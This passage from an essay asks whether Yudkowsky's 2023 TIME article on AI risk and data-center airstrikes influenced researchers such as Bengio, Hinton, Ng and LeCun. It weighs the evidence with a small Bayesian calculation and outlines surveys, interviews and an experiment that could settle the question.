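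Bengio's early April statement, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, gives the same kind of reason. He wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion. He also distanced himself from much of what people had written about existential risk. He answered a question about whether to stop developing AI altogether by saying that the letter did not ask for that. He didn't mention that Yudkowsky had asked for something close to a full stop in TIME a week before.

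Two passages in Bengio's August essay may refer to Yudkowsky without naming him. In the first, Bengio says that he started reading more about AI safety in 2023 and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He doesn't say what he read, but Yudkowsky had been arguing this for two decades. In the second, Bengio criticizes people who express "certainty of upcoming doom" as well as those who ridicule others' views as science fiction. The phrase about doom fits Yudkowsky better than almost anyone. If it was meant for him, Bengio may have seen the TIME article as an example of how he didn't want to sound.

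The fact that neither man cites the article is not strong evidence by itself. A scientist who has changed his mind would rather credit a surprising machine than an opinion piece, and may be right to. Suppose one starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the article influenced Bengio. Suppose also that he would have mentioned it with probability 0.3 if it had influenced him, and 0.05 if it had not. After learning that he did not mention it, the chance becomes

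(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16.

These numbers are invented, but a person's silence about the article is only weak evidence that it didn't influence them, unless we would expect them to acknowledge such an influence. The better evidence is that Hinton and Bengio both give other reasons for the change, which are detailed, similar to each other and sufficient to explain it.

### A quarrel that began before 2023

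The hostility goes back even further than the alarm. In 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, Andrew Ng compared evil AI to overpopulation on Mars. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* gives the comparison in full. He said that people might one day be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars and others would ask how he could not care, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". AI, he said, might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. According to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015), he thought the worst case was mass unemployment, and he said so just as a leading technology figure was warning about AI, the third to do so in a few months.

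A year later Ng told a conference that he did not object to people forming committees to study killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016). LessWrong users had noticed the division too. A March 2015 post there is titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a system whose goals are bad for people.

Yann LeCun's position was just as settled. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* on a Scientific American blog. They argued that AI never had to evolve and so did not develop the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. They wrote that takeover scenarios reflect a misunderstanding of AI and "distract from the more mundane but far more likely risks". LeCun repeated the argument in April 2023, when he told Yudkowsky that an AI would want to dominate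 people only if somebody designed it to.

| Objection | Before 2023 | Since the article |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI is too remote to work on | Ng, 2015 | LeCun |
| AI will have no drive to dominate people | LeCun and Zador, 2019 | LeCun |
| The fear distracts from likelier harms | LeCun and Zador, 2019 | Gebru, Bender and their co-authors |
| Nobody should bomb laboratories or data centers over AI | None | Haldar, Alioto |

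Another common complaint, that fear of AI serves the companies that build it, became prominent in 2023, but the article probably did not cause this. LeCun made the complaint about companies that wanted governments to license large models. It makes little sense as a criticism of Yudkowsky, who wanted those same companies to switch off their computers.

### How rarely researchers objected to the use of force

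Researchers seldom mentioned the proposed airstrikes, the article's most distinctive feature. They would probably have brought them up more often if the article had driven the hostility. Vivek Haldar objected to the strikes, and John Alioto did so at length in 2026. Scott Aaronson described them but did not dwell on them. The other established researchers whose statements survive from the spring of 2023 argued about the pause letter, the extinction statement or AI risk in general.

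Bengio had been hearing many arguments against worrying about catastrophe, and in June 2023 he responded with *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which answers 23 questions written from a skeptic's perspective. The skeptic thinks human-level AI may be centuries away, and that making rules for it now is like writing airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. The skeptic also worries that talk of extinction takes attention from present injustices, that restrictions would harm open science, and that the whole subject is hype serving "a clique of AI experts and a small group of companies". None of the 23 questions concerns airstrikes or the risk of nuclear war.

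The nearest objection is a fear that governments might overreact to the threat of extinction by creating a surveillance state, with cameras around people's necks and every keyboard monitored. That fear is about drastic enforcement, but by a government against its own citizens.

Another question concerns the hardest part of Yudkowsky's proposal: dangerous AI might come from countries that break international treaties "or simply don't sign them". Bengio answers that governments could monitor and punish other states that start secret AI projects, and that international agreements would need "real teeth", but he doesn't say what the punishment should be. So by June a leading researcher was publicly considering how to enforce AI rules against foreign governments, and neither he nor his imagined critic mentioned bombs. Anyone who thinks about a treaty for long enough will reach the problem of countries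 that refuse to join, whether or not they have read the TIME article.

This list was obviously likely to leave out the airstrikes. Bengio was collecting reasons not to worry, while "airstrikes are reckless" is an objection to a policy. People also knew him as a signer of the pause letter and had no reason to challenge him about a proposal he had never made. If Yudkowsky had compiled a list from his own critics that month, it would surely have included the airstrikes.

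In an October 2023 Facebook post, LeCun invited experts who did not believe that AI threatened human extinction to speak up, and Bengio argued with him in the comments. It was a good opportunity to cite the airstrike proposal, because LeCun was trying to show that the worriers were unreasonable. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, he argued that the threats were imaginary and overhyped, and that people could keep control of AI through open-source collaboration. The report is very short, so he may have said more.

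Counting objections can also miss reactions specific to the article, because people argue with claims they think someone might believe. A researcher who considered the proposal to bomb data centers insane might not have bothered to refute it, and might have stopped listening to anyone who sounded like its author.

### Causes that are hard to pull apart

The events of that spring also influenced one another. Yudkowsky wrote his article in response to the pause letter, and TIME might not have published it without the letter. Aaronson began his reply with the letter, whose signers he said agreed about little else, and turned to the article in the next paragraph. Perhaps some readers would have been unconcerned by either text alone but concluded from the two together that a movement would try to shut down their work. Their reaction would have depended on both texts, so it would make little sense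 to ask which mattered more.

Hinton and Bengio are also unrepresentative of researchers in general, because they had spent decades building neural networks and could judge for themselves what GPT-4 implied. A first-year doctoral student was less able to do that and may have relied more on what famous people said in magazines. If the article mattered to any researchers, they were probably people whom reporters never asked about their reasons.

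The article could also have influenced debate without changing anyone's opinion. If worried researchers kept quiet to avoid jokes about Yudkowsky, a survey asking how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was would not detect it, and the people who made the jokes would not say the article had influenced them.

### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers' old posts would be the easiest evidence to collect. One could take a random sample of people who published at the main conferences in 2022, collect everything they posted publicly from January to June 2023, and have readers who don't know the purpose of the study classify each post by subject and tone. GPT-4 came out 15 days before the article and Hinton left Google 33 days after it, so the dates of posts would help separate the effects of those events from the article's. Dates would barely help separate the article's effects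 from those of the pause letter, which was published less than a day earlier. For that, the readers would need to look for links, Yudkowsky's name and words such as "airstrike". The study would miss deleted posts and the many researchers who never post.

Interviews could reach the quieter researchers. The interviewer should first ask what changed the person's mind about AI risk, or about the people who worry about it, and bring up the article only at the end, because mentioning it earlier would prompt people to cite it. Memories are unreliable after more than three years, so emails and messages from 2023 would be better evidence than recollections.

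Only an experiment could show how the article affects readers. It could randomly assign machine learning researchers to read the TIME article, the same article without the airstrike and nuclear passages, the pause letter, or something unrelated. They would then estimate the risk, say whether they want more safety research, and say whether they would sign a public statement about extinction. The last question matters because the article could have made people less willing to state their opinions without changing those opinions. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the airstrike and nuclear passages, which no comparison of events in 2023 can do.

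The number of participants needed in each group is roughly

7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²,

where *a* and *b* are the shares giving a certain answer in the two groups under comparison. This allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If 70 percent of the control group wanted more safety research and the article reduced that to 60, about 350 people per group would be enough, or 1,400 in all. Detecting a drop to 65 percent would take about 5,500, nearly twice as many as answered AI Impacts' largest survey.

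Many researchers have also heard about the airstrike proposal by now, which would weaken the comparison. The best participants would be newcomers to the field who have never read the article and do not recognize Yudkowsky's name. Even then, the experiment would measure the effect on someone who reads the whole text in 2026, after years of other warnings. Estimating the article's effect on the field in 2023 would require multiplying the effect on a reader by the share of researchers who read it, and nobody has measured that share either.
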